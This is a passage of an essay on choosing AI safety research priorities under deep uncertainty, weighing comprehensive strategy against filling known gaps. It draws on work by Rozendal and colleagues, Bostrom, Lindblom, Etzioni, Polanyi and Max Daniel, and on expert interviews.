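# Comprehensive strategy or filling known gaps: which AI safety research keeps its value under deep uncertainty

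## What the disagreement is about

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm and, more broadly, to make their arrival go well. It includes experiments on AI models, policy proposals, forecasts and philosophy. There are far more open questions than people to answer them, and researchers disagree about how to choose which to work on when nobody knows how AI will develop or how companies and governments will respond.

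A researcher with a free year could build a model of the whole AI transition, the period in which AI goes from today's systems to ones that outdo people at most intellectual work. *Macrostrategy research* (2026), a career guide by 80,000 Hours, gives two examples, the scenario *AI 2027* by the AI Futures Project and the updated model that the group released in December 2025. She could instead collect a dataset that nobody has. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a live record of how many people work on each proposed AI safety intervention, and for roughly how long. Or she could work on a concept with no obvious use, such as what makes a mixture of AI systems and people count as one entity.

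She has to choose between the model, the dataset and the concept, even though the model might be wrong on the one point that matters, nobody might read the dataset, and the concept might not lead to anything useful.

### Five kinds of research

*A case for strategy research* (2019), by Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, sorts research by its role in working out what to do. The paper is for readers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good and then do it. Its main subject is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

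Three of their kinds of research form a chain from the abstract to the practical. Values research is about what is worth wanting, and it produces a high-level goal, such as minimising existential risk. Strategy research, which they define as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal", turns that goal into a plan with smaller aims. Tactics research is about how to achieve one of those aims, and the last step is to act. Informing research and improvement research contribute at every level of the chain. Informing research provides knowledge about the world, while improvement research improves the other kinds, for instance by importing a useful model from another field.

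| Kind | What it asks | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Values | What should we value? | If an AI system has interests, do they count morally? |
| Strategy | How can we best reach the goal? | Should less competition to build human-level AI be one of our main aims? |
| Tactics | How do we carry out one part of the plan? | How can the US and Chinese governments come to trust each other on AI? |
| Informing | What is the world like? | When is human-level AI likely to arrive? |
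| Improvement | How can we do the other research better? | How should forecasters combine expert opinions about AI that conflict? |

The authors acknowledge that strategy shades gradually into tactics and that one project can belong to several kinds of research at once. They prefer a broad definition of strategy research that includes gathering facts for a strategic question, whereas a narrow definition would cover only making plans. The choice affects the whole dispute, because under the broad definition a good deal of work that looks like filling gaps counts as strategy research. The authors call their chain a "spine". In replies to Max Daniel, who commented on the essay, they accepted that this image leaves a lot out, since findings at the lower levels also change the strategy above them.

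In this scheme, the model of the AI transition is strategy research that includes a lot of informing research, and the record of who works on what is informing research. The concept fits poorly, because it could count as improvement research only if it improves something, and nobody can yet say what. The poor fit is partly due to the scheme's purpose. Rozendal and colleagues developed it while arguing that strategy research deserved priority, and they wrote on behalf of Convergence, a new organisation that planned to do such research.

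### Theory of impact, macrostrategy and crucial considerations

A theory of impact (also called a theory of change) is a stated chain of steps from a piece of work to the good that people hope it will do. For the record of who works on what, the steps might be: researchers report their hours, the totals show that almost nobody works on some promising intervention, a funder notices and pays for more of it, and the extra work lowers a risk. The chain fails if researchers don't report their hours or if funders already knew about the gap. Most people think it helps to write the steps down, but they disagree about how many of them a researcher needs before she starts.

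Macrostrategy is strategy research about the largest questions affecting the long-term future. According to the EA Forum's *Macrostrategy* entry, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pioneered the field, and it was a core focus of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford that has since closed. Much of it now concerns AI. 80,000 Hours guess that only dozens of people do AI-relevant macrostrategy as their main work. A macrostrategy project can be far from comprehensive. A comprehensive strategy is an end-to-end account of how to reach a high-level goal, with the main uncertainties combined in one model, whereas a macrostrategy paper may only draw attention to one neglected problem, such as who should govern resources in space.

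A crucial consideration is an idea or fact that, once noticed, would overturn a judgement about which goals or actions are worth pursuing. Bostrom (2014) illustrates this in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* with a hiker navigating by map and compass. The hiker is working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load, then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, which makes all the careful reasoning about direction worthless.

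Bostrom's longer example is whether to fund nanotechnology. Its uses in medicine and clean energy are reasons to fund it, while its use in weapons is a reason not to. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will build it, which is another reason to fund it. But if the responsible side is already ahead, more money only shortens the time for preparation. Bostrom adds several more steps to the argument and finds no clear reason to think they are the last. Someone partway through such an argument faces sign uncertainty, meaning they don't know whether an action does more good than harm.

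Bostrom also uses the term "crucial consideration component" for an argument, idea or datum that settles nothing on its own but might overturn a plan when combined with something else. A researcher could defend her useless-looking concept on those grounds, but the problem is that the same defence would work for almost anything.

### Deep uncertainty and ordinary risk

An engineer planning a sea wall may have a century of measurements. She can use them to estimate the yearly chance that a storm tops a wall of a given height, multiply that chance by the damage a flood would do, and compare the result with the cost of building higher. This is ordinary risk, where the odds are known well enough to calculate with.

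Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the probabilities, the model, or even the possible outcomes. *Deep Uncertainty*, a set of course notes, gives the long-term impact of AI on society and the economy as an example, and uses storm surge with very long records as an example of well-established probabilities. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, in a work also titled *Deep Uncertainty*, consider expert disagreement about the odds and doubt about the model's structure more important and harder to handle than uncertainty to which people can attach a probability.

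When there are *n* possible outcomes and no grounds for favouring any of them, giving each a probability of 1/*n* makes expected value depend on how one divides up the outcomes. One reader proposed this rule as an objection in the discussion of *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*. If the outcomes are "AI goes well" and "AI goes badly", the bad one gets 1/2. If the bad outcome is split into a takeover by AI, catastrophic misuse by people, and a coup that uses AI, three of the four outcomes are bad, and the probability of a bad one rises to 3/4. A project that helps only in the bad cases then looks 50% more valuable, though nobody has learned anything new. The rule also needs a complete list of outcomes, which nobody has under deep uncertainty.

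The objection still has some force, because people have to choose, and a choice usually makes more sense on some odds than on others. The course notes also concede that every probability rests on assumptions, even one that looks objective, so the difference between ordinary risk and deep uncertainty is probably one of degree.

### The map with blank patches

Gap-filling research consists of bounded projects that each answer one known open question, without a full account of how the answer will be used. The field is usually pictured as a map that shows earlier work and leaves open questions blank. Researchers have published such maps for AI safety, and a newcomer can pick an open question from one and start.

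People who map the gaps in a field can only mark the ones they can conceive of. In *Ignorance in Educational Research*, Wagner (1993) distinguished blank spots from blind spots. As Gough (2015) explains the terms, researchers know enough to ask about a blank spot but not to answer the question, while they don't know enough to ask about a blind spot, or even to care about it. Before anyone thought of AI as a possible existential risk, a list of such risks would not have had even an empty row for it.

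One partial remedy for unknown unknowns is to consult people with different knowledge, who can point out what a person can't list for herself. *How can we know unknown unknowns?* (i2Insights, 2019) adds that people tend to choose friends who share their beliefs, and so their blind spots too. Another partial remedy is to investigate how much a list of known questions leaves out. *Crucial questions for longtermists*, Convergence Analysis's long list of open questions about strategy for the long-term future, includes the questions of what important risks the rest of the list omits and how often people have discovered new risks in the past. A good answer to the second question would give some idea of how much is missing, though not of what it is.

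A gap may also exist because the question isn't worth answering. Other gaps exist because the question is intractable, and a newcomer may not hear about the people who tried to answer it and gave up. Rozendal and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as a line of research matures, because the remaining questions are conceptually hard, need information that doesn't exist yet, or belong to a more practical level. If they are right, a gap is better evidence of an opportunity in a young field than in an old one.

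Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar (2026) object to picking gaps this way for a separate reason in *Which questions can't we punt?*. They write that a general argument for an area being important and neglected isn't enough to justify working on it, because many of its questions may be better left for later.

### Width, clarity of use and timing

That complaint is about timing, which people often confuse with how broad a project should be and how clear its use must be beforehand.

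A project's width is how much of the world it considers. *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* contrasts two kinds of work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Most researchers advance a single approach, while a few do the wider work of studying the motivations, strengths and weaknesses of many approaches in the hope of gaining strategic clarity.

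Clarity of use is how much of a project's theory of impact has been worked out before the project begins. It doesn't depend on how wide the project is. A funder who models all the main risks in order to divide a fixed budget among them has a very wide project with a very clear use. Assembling a small dataset just because nobody else has is a narrow project, but it can be done without a use in mind.

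The key idea about timing is the deferrable question, which can be left to later people or AI systems without loss because no earlier decision depends on it. Vaintrob and colleagues use a diagram that arranges questions by the period they concern and by how specific they are. The further off the period, the more of the specific questions they would postpone. How to share out galaxies is a specific question about a distant period, so it can wait. But they would start now on how beings of vastly different scales could relate to each other in healthy ways. The answer may not matter until late, but finding it might need new theory and many years of work done in sequence.

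Confusing these matters leads to bad arguments. A critic who says that a grand model of the AI transition "helps nobody decide anything this year" could be objecting to its breadth, its lack of a named user, or its timing. A modeller who replies by naming a user has answered only the second objection.

Each of the four main positions is based on a different part of this disagreement, and one person can hold more than one. Vaintrob and colleagues, for example, ask for more work of the kind they favour but don't want everyone to switch to it.

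- **Comprehensive strategy first:** researchers should work out an end-to-end account of how to reach the goal before they commit most of their effort to its parts.
- **Filling known gaps:** researchers should answer bounded open questions one at a time, and leave it to others to find uses for the answers and fit them together.
- **Only what cannot wait:** researchers should answer the questions on which near-term decisions depend and hand the deferrable ones to later people, who will have more capable AI to help them.
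- **Foundational work:** researchers should look for a better ontology, the set of linked concepts with which a field describes and explains its subject, even while nobody can say what it will be good for.

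## The case for a comprehensive strategy first

### Acting without knowing what helps

Rozendal and colleagues argue for strategy first because of strategic uncertainty, which means not knowing which actions help, which do nothing and which do harm. A funder in this position can't assume that paying for more safety work is at worst a waste of money.

To judge how uncertain a field is, they describe what strategic clarity would look like. People would know the relevant actors, the actions open to them, how the future might develop after each action, and which sequences of actions make good plans. They would also know how to rank the plans, and that they hadn't missed any important considerations. The authors believed that people working on existential risk had only a basic understanding of all of these. Because of blind spots, nobody can be sure they have considered everything important, so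 by that standard a field could do strategy research forever without finishing.

People who skip strategy research still act on some model of how the world works, but they haven't examined it. For example, they might assume that when something seems important, they should try to persuade influential people of it. They might then approach the wrong policymakers, or approach the right ones badly, and make governments less likely to take existential risk seriously, which is hard to undo. Unexamined models are also more likely to be wrong in a new field, where few people have thought about them and events have rarely tested them.

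The authors conclude that high-level research should get priority. They expect it to do less direct harm than action, because its recommendations are general and there is time to correct a mistake before anyone acts on it. They also think high-level research makes other information more useful. Someone who reads about a better method of writing genes, for example, can't tell how to respond without some idea of which dangers the method affects.

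An obvious objection to putting strategy first is that people often learn what works by trying things. Rozendal and his coauthors had written that strategic uncertainty lowers the value of interacting with the world, since the interaction could backfire. When questioned, Rozendal conceded that "interacting" was the wrong word and that he had meant trying to change things. A researcher can learn a lot at little risk by being part of a system and watching it from the inside. This weakens the case for finishing strategy research before doing anything else, because she can talk to officials about how they make decisions long before she has a plan to propose to them.

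Strategy research can also do harm, as the same authors acknowledge. It may uncover new dangers that malicious people can exploit. It may also overstate the uncertainty, leading careful people to hold back while careless ones go ahead.

### The S-curve model

The paper doesn't call for everyone to do strategy research. It proposes a model of where extra effort is worth most, in which the total value of research at each level (values, strategy, tactics) follows an s-curve over time, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

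Rozendal and colleagues give two causes for the slow start. First, the level above may still be unsettled. People who are unsure of their values, for example, may waste time on strategic questions that turn out not to matter to them. Second, the problems are vague and tangled, so somebody has to separate them and work out which are central. Progress speeds up in the middle phase because answers from the level above rule out irrelevant questions and each successful project suggests several more. It slows again once researchers have solved the big questions or found them intractable. By then the level below has got through its own slow start, and extra work is worth more there.

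The authors summarise the model in the rule "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". In 2019 they thought this level was strategy, because the goal of reducing existential risk was clear enough, but people still disagreed substantially about questions that would change priorities, such as when AI would take off and how likely civilisation would be to recover from a collapse. They would still keep some people on moral philosophy and some on tactics, partly because a field that already has tactical researchers can respond faster to a new strategic insight.

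They offer no equation or data for the curve, but the simplest s-curve is the logistic. If *V* is the value achieved so far, *K* the ceiling and *r* a growth rate, then value grows at the rate *rV*(1 − *V*/*K*). Growth is fastest when *V* is half of *K*, and it is the same at 10% of the ceiling as at 90%, 0.09*rK*. So researchers can't tell from slow progress alone whether they are near the start, where continuing will bring faster progress, or near the top, where they should move down a level. The model is consistent with both the authors' view that strategy research was well short of the top and Max Daniel's view that it had nearly exhausted the big insights it could reliably find.

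### Combining the estimates

*We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* (2023), a forum post, applies the case for strategy to AI and makes it more specific by separating parameter estimates from holistic macrostrategy. Parameter estimates are forecasts of single quantities, such as when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, how fast AI will improve around that time (the "takeoff speed"), and how hard alignment will be. Holistic macrostrategy combines these estimates into one model that can guide action. The post guessed that hundreds of people were working on alignment and fewer than 20 were mainly trying to build combined models. 80,000 Hours later guessed that dozens were working on AI-relevant macrostrategy of all kinds, so comparing the two guesses doesn't show whether more people are now building combined models.

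One reason to combine estimates is that they interact. A research agenda that needs 15 years is a poor choice if AGI is likely in ten, however good it is. The kind of system that first reaches AGI also affects takeoff speed, which affects whether people can oversee AI systems in the way some agendas assume.

Planning around the average arrival time of AGI can lead to choosing the wrong research agenda. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or in 15. One agenda takes 9 years and would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and another takes 3 years and would cut it by 6. A planner who uses only the average, 10 years, will choose the longer agenda because it seems to finish in time. But it has a 50% chance of finishing too late, so its expected reduction is 5 points, less than the 6 points from the shorter agenda, which finishes in time in both cases.

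This example takes only two forecasts and a minute of arithmetic. It is a good reason to combine the estimates that affect a particular decision, but a much weaker one to put every major uncertainty into one model. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, met a similar problem when it considered calculating the expected value of very different approaches to giving. Most of the inputs would have been poorly grounded, and it was unclear how much weight the result deserved.

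The discussion under the 2023 post shows how unstable such an input can be. When a reader asked about takeoff speed, the post's author first estimated that it would take a year or two to go from AI that isn't yet very disruptive to AI, or whoever controls it, running the world. The author later withdrew this and gave a 90% range of 6 months to 15 years, with a median of about 3.5 years. Some plans that make sense in a 15-year transition would be hopeless in a 6-month one. The reader wanted strategies to include an explanation of how they would work across a range of takeoff speeds, and a combined model seems better used for that than for making a single recommendation.

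### Heavy tails and the problem of recognition

The other main argument in the 2023 post is that the effectiveness of AI interventions is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are so much more effective than the rest that they account for much of the total impact. The author estimates, without data, that the best interventions have more than 100 times the expected effectiveness of the median one. If that is right, choosing what to work on matters far more than working a little harder on something already chosen.

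Even if the figure is right, it helps only people who can recognise the best options in advance. If 100 projects cost the same, and 99 are worth 1 unit each while one is worth 100, a funder who picks at random gets about 2 units on average. If strategy research gives her a shortlist of ten and she picks at random from that, the average rises to 10.9 when the best project is always on the list, and to about 6 when it is there half the time. If the list is no better than chance, the average stays at about 2.

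The research also costs money. If it uses half her budget, the researchers have to keep the best project on the shortlist about 30% of the time to break even. Strategy research could therefore be wrong most of the time and still be worth paying for, which is the strongest point in favour of the argument. But in this example the researchers need to do three times as well as chance, and nobody has shown that they can. Their success is hard to judge even afterwards because, as Rozendal and colleagues concede, it is difficult to trace good outcomes back to particular strategy projects.

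The 2023 post also applies the heavy-tail idea to the long-term future. If the first superintelligent systems fix the values that will control the future, avoiding extinction could still leave most of the possible value unrealised. The post gives the example of a world where everybody lives as well as the very rich do today, but people never leave Earth. For someone who wants as many flourishing lives as possible, this would be almost worthless compared with a future in which civilisation spreads beyond Earth. The post concludes that safety researchers should also care which developer builds superintelligence first and whose values its AI has, and that these questions are more strategic than technical. People who would be happy with the world in the example have much less reason to accept this conclusion.

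### Did the field already have a plan?

These arguments would matter less if the people working on AI safety already shared a plan. A newcomer with a background in business strategy asked roughly 30 people in AI at an effective altruism conference what the overall plan was. They didn't agree, and many didn't think of their own work in terms of a broader plan. The newcomer then wrote a forum post calling for a comprehensive, centralised, high-level plan that the whole community would keep up to date.

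The post's test for a comprehensive plan is whether AI would be safe if a project succeeded completely. If researchers found a way to control even a misaligned superintelligence, somebody would still have to make every developer use it. A treaty between the US and China would need enforcement, and it might not bind other countries or small groups. The writer thought the field had neglected how to get everyone to adopt a solution, because nobody had laid out all the steps together.

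Thirty informal conversations at one conference are weak evidence. The writer also searched strategy organisations' websites and some forum posts, but described the search as light and open to confirmation bias. Experienced researchers may coordinate through published agendas and private conversations that a newcomer doesn't see.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) was more systematic. McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for FAR.AI, a research organisation, between March 2023 and February 2024, using a standard list of questions that changed somewhat along the way. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, what the AI safety community would have done in a world where it prevented one, which research was most promising, and what mistakes the community had made. He chose interviewees partly at random, while aiming for senior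 people with varied opinions and backgrounds whom he could easily reach.

| Topic | What respondents told McLean |
|---|---|
| First human-level AI | 7 expected it to resemble the language models of the time; 4 expected something quite different |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | 7 accepted this story to some degree; 2 rejected it |
| Ways to prevent a catastrophe | 8 named technical solutions, 7 regulation, 6 a safety mindset among AI developers, 4 better basic understanding |
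| Most promising research | 6 chose mechanistic interpretability and 2 spoke against it; 4 chose black-box evaluations; 4 wanted more work useful for governance |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development | 3 thought it was a mistake; 1 was in favour |

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network operates internally, while black-box evaluations test a model's behaviour from the outside. The numbers include only people who raised a view, so other respondents didn't necessarily disagree with it. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a historically influential group that many respondents criticised. McLean found more disagreement than he expected.

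The interviewer didn't ask whether there was a shared plan. People can disagree about which method is most promising and still divide the work sensibly, so the interviews are better evidence of disagreement about strategy than of poor coordination. The interviews also predate several published plans.

In 2025 Google published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, and MIRI published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. A reader of the call for a central plan recommended the first for alignment and the second for governance. *A Narrow Path* starts with a pause in AI development and sets out the policies the pause would need. The person who made the call already considered it good enough to be the community's first shared plan, though it needed more detail on enforcement. The complaint that there are no plans is therefore out of date, but it is still fair to say that none of them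 has become the plan everyone works from, and Google's covers mainly the technical side.

The series *History's Grandest Projects* has the same aim. It sets out to build tools that help the branches of AI safety coordinate, extending MTAIR, an earlier project that modelled the risks. It takes the view that no single team can develop a grand strategy.

### How researchers tackle the big questions, and what it costs

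Much of this work consists of what *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* (Muehlhauser, 2022) calls worldview investigations: fairly thorough reports that give a tentative, numerical best guess on a fundamental question about AI strategy, or on a consideration that should noticeably change the answer to one.

Answers to these questions could redirect a lot of money and talent. For example, if there were good arguments that alignment is very hard, funders could spend heavily on persuading companies and governments to cooperate. If there were good arguments that it is easy, they might help the most responsible developers move faster. These policies work against each other, so even a modestly better estimate of how hard alignment is could be valuable.

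Muehlhauser advises researchers to tackle the main question directly and reach a numerical answer, even if they can't fully justify it and will revise it later. Researchers who work this way divide the question into the parts that matter most, define terms so that evidence can bear on them, and connect each part to the available evidence, which is usually weak. They share rough drafts early and pursue side issues only if these are likely to change the approximate conclusion. Someone who wants to follow every interesting question will probably be unhappy doing this.

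Ajeya Cotra's report on biological anchors is a well-known example. It forecasts when AI will transform the world by using comparisons with biology, such as the amount of computation a human brain does. Cotra estimated the arrival date itself, while a more cautious researcher might have studied only trends in the cost of computing. She treated many of the smaller questions briefly or badly, and other people then wrote reports about them. So a rough picture of the whole can give later gap-filling projects a clear use.

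Comprehensive strategy research takes a lot of work. Open Philanthropy's series on when transformative AI will arrive, which includes Cotra's report, runs to about 1,185 pages, while Joseph Carlsmith's report on the risk from power-seeking AI is only about 90. Muehlhauser finds that the analyses he learns most from often take one to five years of full-time work. In his experience, one-off papers of under 100 pages add little to strategic understanding, because they can't be thorough enough to persuade anyone or to support later work.

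One reader found this an odd claim, since research normally advances through short papers that other people criticise and combine. Muehlhauser's example was Saif Khan's series of papers on the supply chain for computer chips. Muehlhauser couldn't tell from the first five whether Khan was making real strategic progress, but by about the eighth, roughly two years in, Muehlhauser could see a robust case for particular policies. The reader pointed out that many of the early papers were short and people could criticise each one as it came out. Muehlhauser replied that this works when one author or team carries the context from paper to paper, but almost never works when different authors build on each other's short papers.

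That reply is an opinion based on experience, and no count of successes and failures supports it. If it is right, continuity matters more than length. Someone who spends years filling related gaps could develop a strategic picture without setting out to.

Few people are suited to the work, but a newcomer can test her fit in stages. She might start by checking whether she can imagine spending a day on one of the questions. If she can, she reads enough to begin and sets aside a day, in which she should manage at least two hours of focused work. The next stage is four weeks with about 60 hours of focused work, followed by several months on a rough draft. Most people will probably stop in the first few stages, before they have spent much time.

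Strategy research also takes time, which is a problem for the interaction argument. A five-year investigation can't inform a decision due in three years. Rozendal and colleagues accept that the more likely human-level AI is to arrive soon, the stronger the case for acting on current best guesses. In 2019 they were unsure enough about timing to think slower strategies were still worth pursuing. Anyone who expects AGI within a few years has much less reason to agree.

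### Who would adopt the plan, and what if it is wrong?

Rozendal and colleagues raise the possibility that enough strategic knowledge already exists but too few people are willing and able to act on it, though they found it hard to judge how likely this was. If that is the case, money would do more good spent on lobbying or on helping sensible people gain influence.

Their organisation, Convergence, later published its own strategy. The writer who called for a central plan considered it one of the closest things to what was needed and complained that nobody had heard of it. This was one person's impression after a quick search, but it suggests that writing a strategy is easier than getting people to notice it.

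Adoption is even harder when the most important readers work for AI companies. According to the 2023 post, researchers probably won't find a complete solution to alignment in advance that any developer could simply apply. Much would depend on what the first developer of AGI does in the last two years or so, when it knows what its system looks like. This is a reason to consider early which companies are likely to build AGI and how seriously they take safety. It also means that a plan agreed only among outside researchers would leave out the people who have to carry it out.

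A shared plan can also spread one mistake to everyone. Suppose ten teams each have to make an assumption about what kind of AI will matter, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If they choose independently, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million, compared with 30% if they all copy one plan. But sharing a plan is better if every team has to be right for the work to succeed, because the chance of that is 70% with a shared plan and less than 3% if the teams choose independently. So it makes sense to share a plan for parts that have to fit together, such as a safety technique and the law that makes companies use it. Teams should make different assumptions when they are searching for something and one success is enough.

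Real teams are never fully independent. Four of the people McLean interviewed worried that many in AI safety don't think enough for themselves, and some of the concern was about deference to a few leading figures. As a possible example, Daniel Filan said that many people once expected the first general AI to look like AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because everyone was excited about that breakthrough. He suspected that people were making the same mistake with language models. An official plan could make this worse by giving the popular assumption more authority.

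Supporters of a central plan reply that people should revise it whenever someone proposes a better version, and they expect its visible flaws to attract people who can fix them. If trying many things at once is the best approach, they say, that should be the plan. This process deals with flaws that people can see, but it won't catch an assumption that nobody questions.

Strategy also doesn't require everyone to accept one model. Stein-Perlman (2023) describes ten ways to frame AI strategy, some covering the whole subject and others covering only a part or prompting people to think about one aspect. A funder could use several of these frames and deliberately support teams whose assumptions conflict. She would need to do some strategic work to identify the competing assumptions, but she wouldn't have to decide which are right before the rest of the research could start.

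## The case for filling known gaps one at a time

### Muddling through

Some people doubt that anyone could write a plan covering everything, however long they had. Lindblom (1959) made the best-known version of this argument in *The Science of 'Muddling' Through*, where he imagined a government administrator in charge of inflation policy. The administrator could begin by ranking every value at stake, such as full employment, reasonable profits, the safety of small savings and the avoidance of a stock market crash. This would require finding out how much people care about each value and how much of one they would give up for another. The administrator would then list all possible policies, from abolishing markets to removing every public control, and compare them to find the best overall.

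Or he could try to keep prices level, watch one or two other goals such as full employment, and ignore the rest for now. Lindblom called this the method of successive limited comparisons, or "muddling through". The University of Utah course page *"Muddling Through"?* describes how the two methods differ.

| | Comprehensive method | Successive limited comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Values | The analyst settles the goals before studying policies | The analyst chooses goals and policies together |
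| Means and ends | The analyst fixes the ends, then looks for means | Means and ends are hard to separate, so this procedure is of limited use |
| Test of a good policy | It is the best means to the chosen ends | Analysts agree on the policy, even if they don't agree on what it is for |
| Coverage | The analysis includes every important factor | The analysis leaves out important outcomes, policies and values |
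| Theory | Analysts often rely on it heavily | Comparing one policy with another largely replaces it |

Lindblom thought the comprehensive method could work only for very simple problems, because complex ones involve more values than anyone can systematically compare. The number of cases also grows quickly with the number of uncertainties. A model of the AI transition with ten uncertainties, each with three possible states, has 59,049 combinations. A person who spent a minute on each would need nearly 1,000 hours. A computer would be much faster, but somebody would still have to judge how likely each combination is and how good or bad it would be, and people with different values would judge differently.

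Muddling through avoids some of this disagreement. People who worry about AI takeover and people who worry about criminals using AI might both want developers to report their largest training runs, and they don't have to settle which danger is worse. A dataset on those runs would also be useful to both groups.

Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning has held up better than his alternative. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism Dead yet Flourishing*, finds that the evidence for two of its foundations, the limits of individual thinking and the effect of conflicting preferences on policy, has grown stronger since 1959. He is less positive about muddling through as a complete method. According to Clausen (2015), in *Jonathan Bendor*, he thinks its parts work better as separate tools. The main ones are looking for options close to current practice, improving them through repeated small changes,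 and having many people work on a problem independently. Because these can be combined with other tools, showing that comprehensive planning fails isn't enough to show that researchers should only fill gaps.

Lindblom was also writing about policy, where a government can often see the result of one step before it takes the next. If prices keep rising, it can try something else. A mistake with very powerful AI might leave nobody able to try again. But a failed research project is usually easier to recover from than a failed policy. A dataset that nobody uses wastes a few months but doesn't prevent researchers from trying other projects. Muddling through is therefore a more reasonable way to choose research projects than to decide when to release a dangerous system.

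### Mixed scanning

In 1967 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a third approach, "mixed scanning". *Mixed-Scanning Revisited* (Etzioni 1999) summarizes the case for it. He agreed that comprehensive planning was utopian, since nobody has the resources or abilities it requires. But he thought that people who take only small steps miss chances for major innovation, and that their steps often depend on an earlier, larger decision. After the Second World War, for example, the United States decided to contain the Soviet Union rather than let it expand or try to free the countries under Soviet control. The many smaller decisions American officials then made in Greece, Turkey and Iran make sense only in light of that larger one.

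Mixed scanning combines a rough look at everything with a close look at a few parts, and includes rules for dividing effort between the two. A funder of AI safety research might spend a few weeks each year reviewing every area, then pay for detailed projects in three of them. If companies began building a very different kind of AI, the funder would spend more time on the broad review.

Etzioni's point about hidden large decisions also applies to gap-filling research. Someone who looks for gaps in the testing of language models relies on an earlier judgement that language models are the systems that matter. If that judgement is wrong, she could fill every gap she finds without learning much about the AI that causes trouble. A broad review might catch the mistake, but it is hard to say how broad or frequent the review should be. Etzioni acknowledged that his 1967 article had led to a lot of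 discussion and some applications, but very little empirical research.

### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

If researchers each answer a separate question, the answers still have to fit together. Polanyi (1962) argued in *The Republic of Science* that scientists can achieve this without anyone in charge.

Polanyi asks how a group of helpers could finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as quickly as possible. Sharing out the pieces and having everyone work alone wouldn't work, because with ten helpers, two neighbouring pieces would have only about a one in ten chance of being in the same pile. Giving each helper a full set of pieces would hardly be faster than having one good person do the puzzle. Polanyi's solution is for everybody to work on the same puzzle in sight of the others, so that whenever one person fits a piece, the rest can see what has become possible. A supervisor who chose every move would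 limit the group to what one person could work out.

Scientists follow each other's progress by reading published results. Each looks for a problem of the right difficulty for them, given what others have found, and nobody has to know what the combined result will be. Polanyi thought that if scientists stopped hearing about each other's work, they would soon run out of worthwhile problems. This is a good reason to publish small findings quickly and keep track of who is working on what.

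The jigsaw comparison is less convincing in other ways. All the pieces of a jigsaw belong to one picture, but research results may not. A helper knows at once whether a piece fits, whereas a researcher who publishes a dataset may wait years to find out whether it helps anyone. AI companies also keep some of their results private, so outside researchers can see only part of what has been found.

A bigger problem is that Polanyi's criteria for good scientific work leave out usefulness to society. He lists plausibility, originality and scientific value, which he divides into accuracy, importance to the rest of the science and the interest of the subject. He thought it "impossible and indeed nonsensical" to guide science towards public welfare, whereas AI safety researchers want their research to make AI safer. His argument gives them a reason to let individuals choose their own problems, but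 they still need some way to favour problems that matter for safety.

### Max Daniel's easy wins

Max Daniel made a more direct case for gap-filling in his 2019 comment on the essay by Rozendal and colleagues. He thought there was very little room left for useful strategy research that involved no data and no tactical work, and that effective altruists had already done most of it for existential risk. He thought this work had produced some valuable insights, such as that humanity faces far more existential risk from its own activities than from nature. He expected that many crucial considerations were still undiscovered, but the remaining questions seemed to him either very hard or answerable only by people who knew a particular setting well, for example through information from inside an organisation.

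Daniel's main evidence was the lack of recent results from strategy research, even though the Future of Humanity Institute and others had put substantial resources into it. If more of this research were still very valuable, he would have expected to be able to name more specific, useful findings from the previous five years. This evidence is only moderately strong, because strategic ideas can influence people who don't remember where they got them. Daniel said he was mostly stating his view, and had thought about the essay itself for one minute and the wider question for between 1 and 1,000 hours, depending on how one counts.

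He preferred what he called easy wins, and gave these examples:

- more complete data on what goes into AI research and what comes out of it
- a list of AI capability milestones that forecasters can use
- interviews with US government officials to find out how they understand AI
- an accessible summary of theories about why the Industrial Revolution happened when and where it did
- an accessible summary of which properties of AI matter most for its effect on economic growth
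- various specific questions about China

Daniel thought he could list 10 to 100 such projects. For each, he would pay a significant amount of money for an answer he could trust, provided he didn't have to do the research himself. This is a useful test for a gap because it requires that at least one person wants the answer. But it is a low bar, as Daniel suspected, since someone can want an answer that wouldn't affect any decision.

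The projects are also easy only for the right person. Many of them require expertise in an established field or the kind of initiative it takes to start a company. Daniel wanted effective altruists to value both more highly, so that they could complete more of these projects in future.

Kristoffersson, who co-wrote the essay, replied for Convergence. He agreed that strategy research is useless without any data or tactical work, but he thought a small amount of both could support a lot of valuable strategy. He added that deciding which data to collect is itself a strategic question. For example, interviewing American officials, which is on Daniel's list, makes sense only if the American government is likely to matter. But making that judgment takes an afternoon, so Kristoffersson's point doesn't show that a large strategic project should come first.

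Rozendal noticed that nearly all the examples were about AI and asked whether that was the only area with easy wins. Daniel answered that AI was just what he had thought about most recently, and that he strongly suspected there were easy wins in other areas. A list of gaps therefore depends a good deal on what its author has been thinking about.

Daniel and Rozendal also disagreed about what good strategy work looks like. Daniel compared it to executives debating their company's strategy in a meeting, rather than to Newton developing his mechanics. Rozendal replied that good company strategies draw on a lot of research by employees and consultants. Companies can also check their strategies against their profits, and organisations working on existential risk have nothing similar. This is a reason to do strategic research carefully, but it is also a problem for gap-filling, since researchers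 have no similar way to check whether they are filling the right gaps.

Daniel suggested that the two sides were making different predictions, and that Convergence could prove him wrong by producing valuable strategy research within a few years. Kristoffersson hoped to do so, but warned that foundational research can take longer to prove useful.

### What a project leaves behind

The argument so far has assumed that a project's value lies in its answer. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, thinks this assumption leaves out most of the value of AI governance research, which studies how people make decisions about AI and which institutions would help them decide well.

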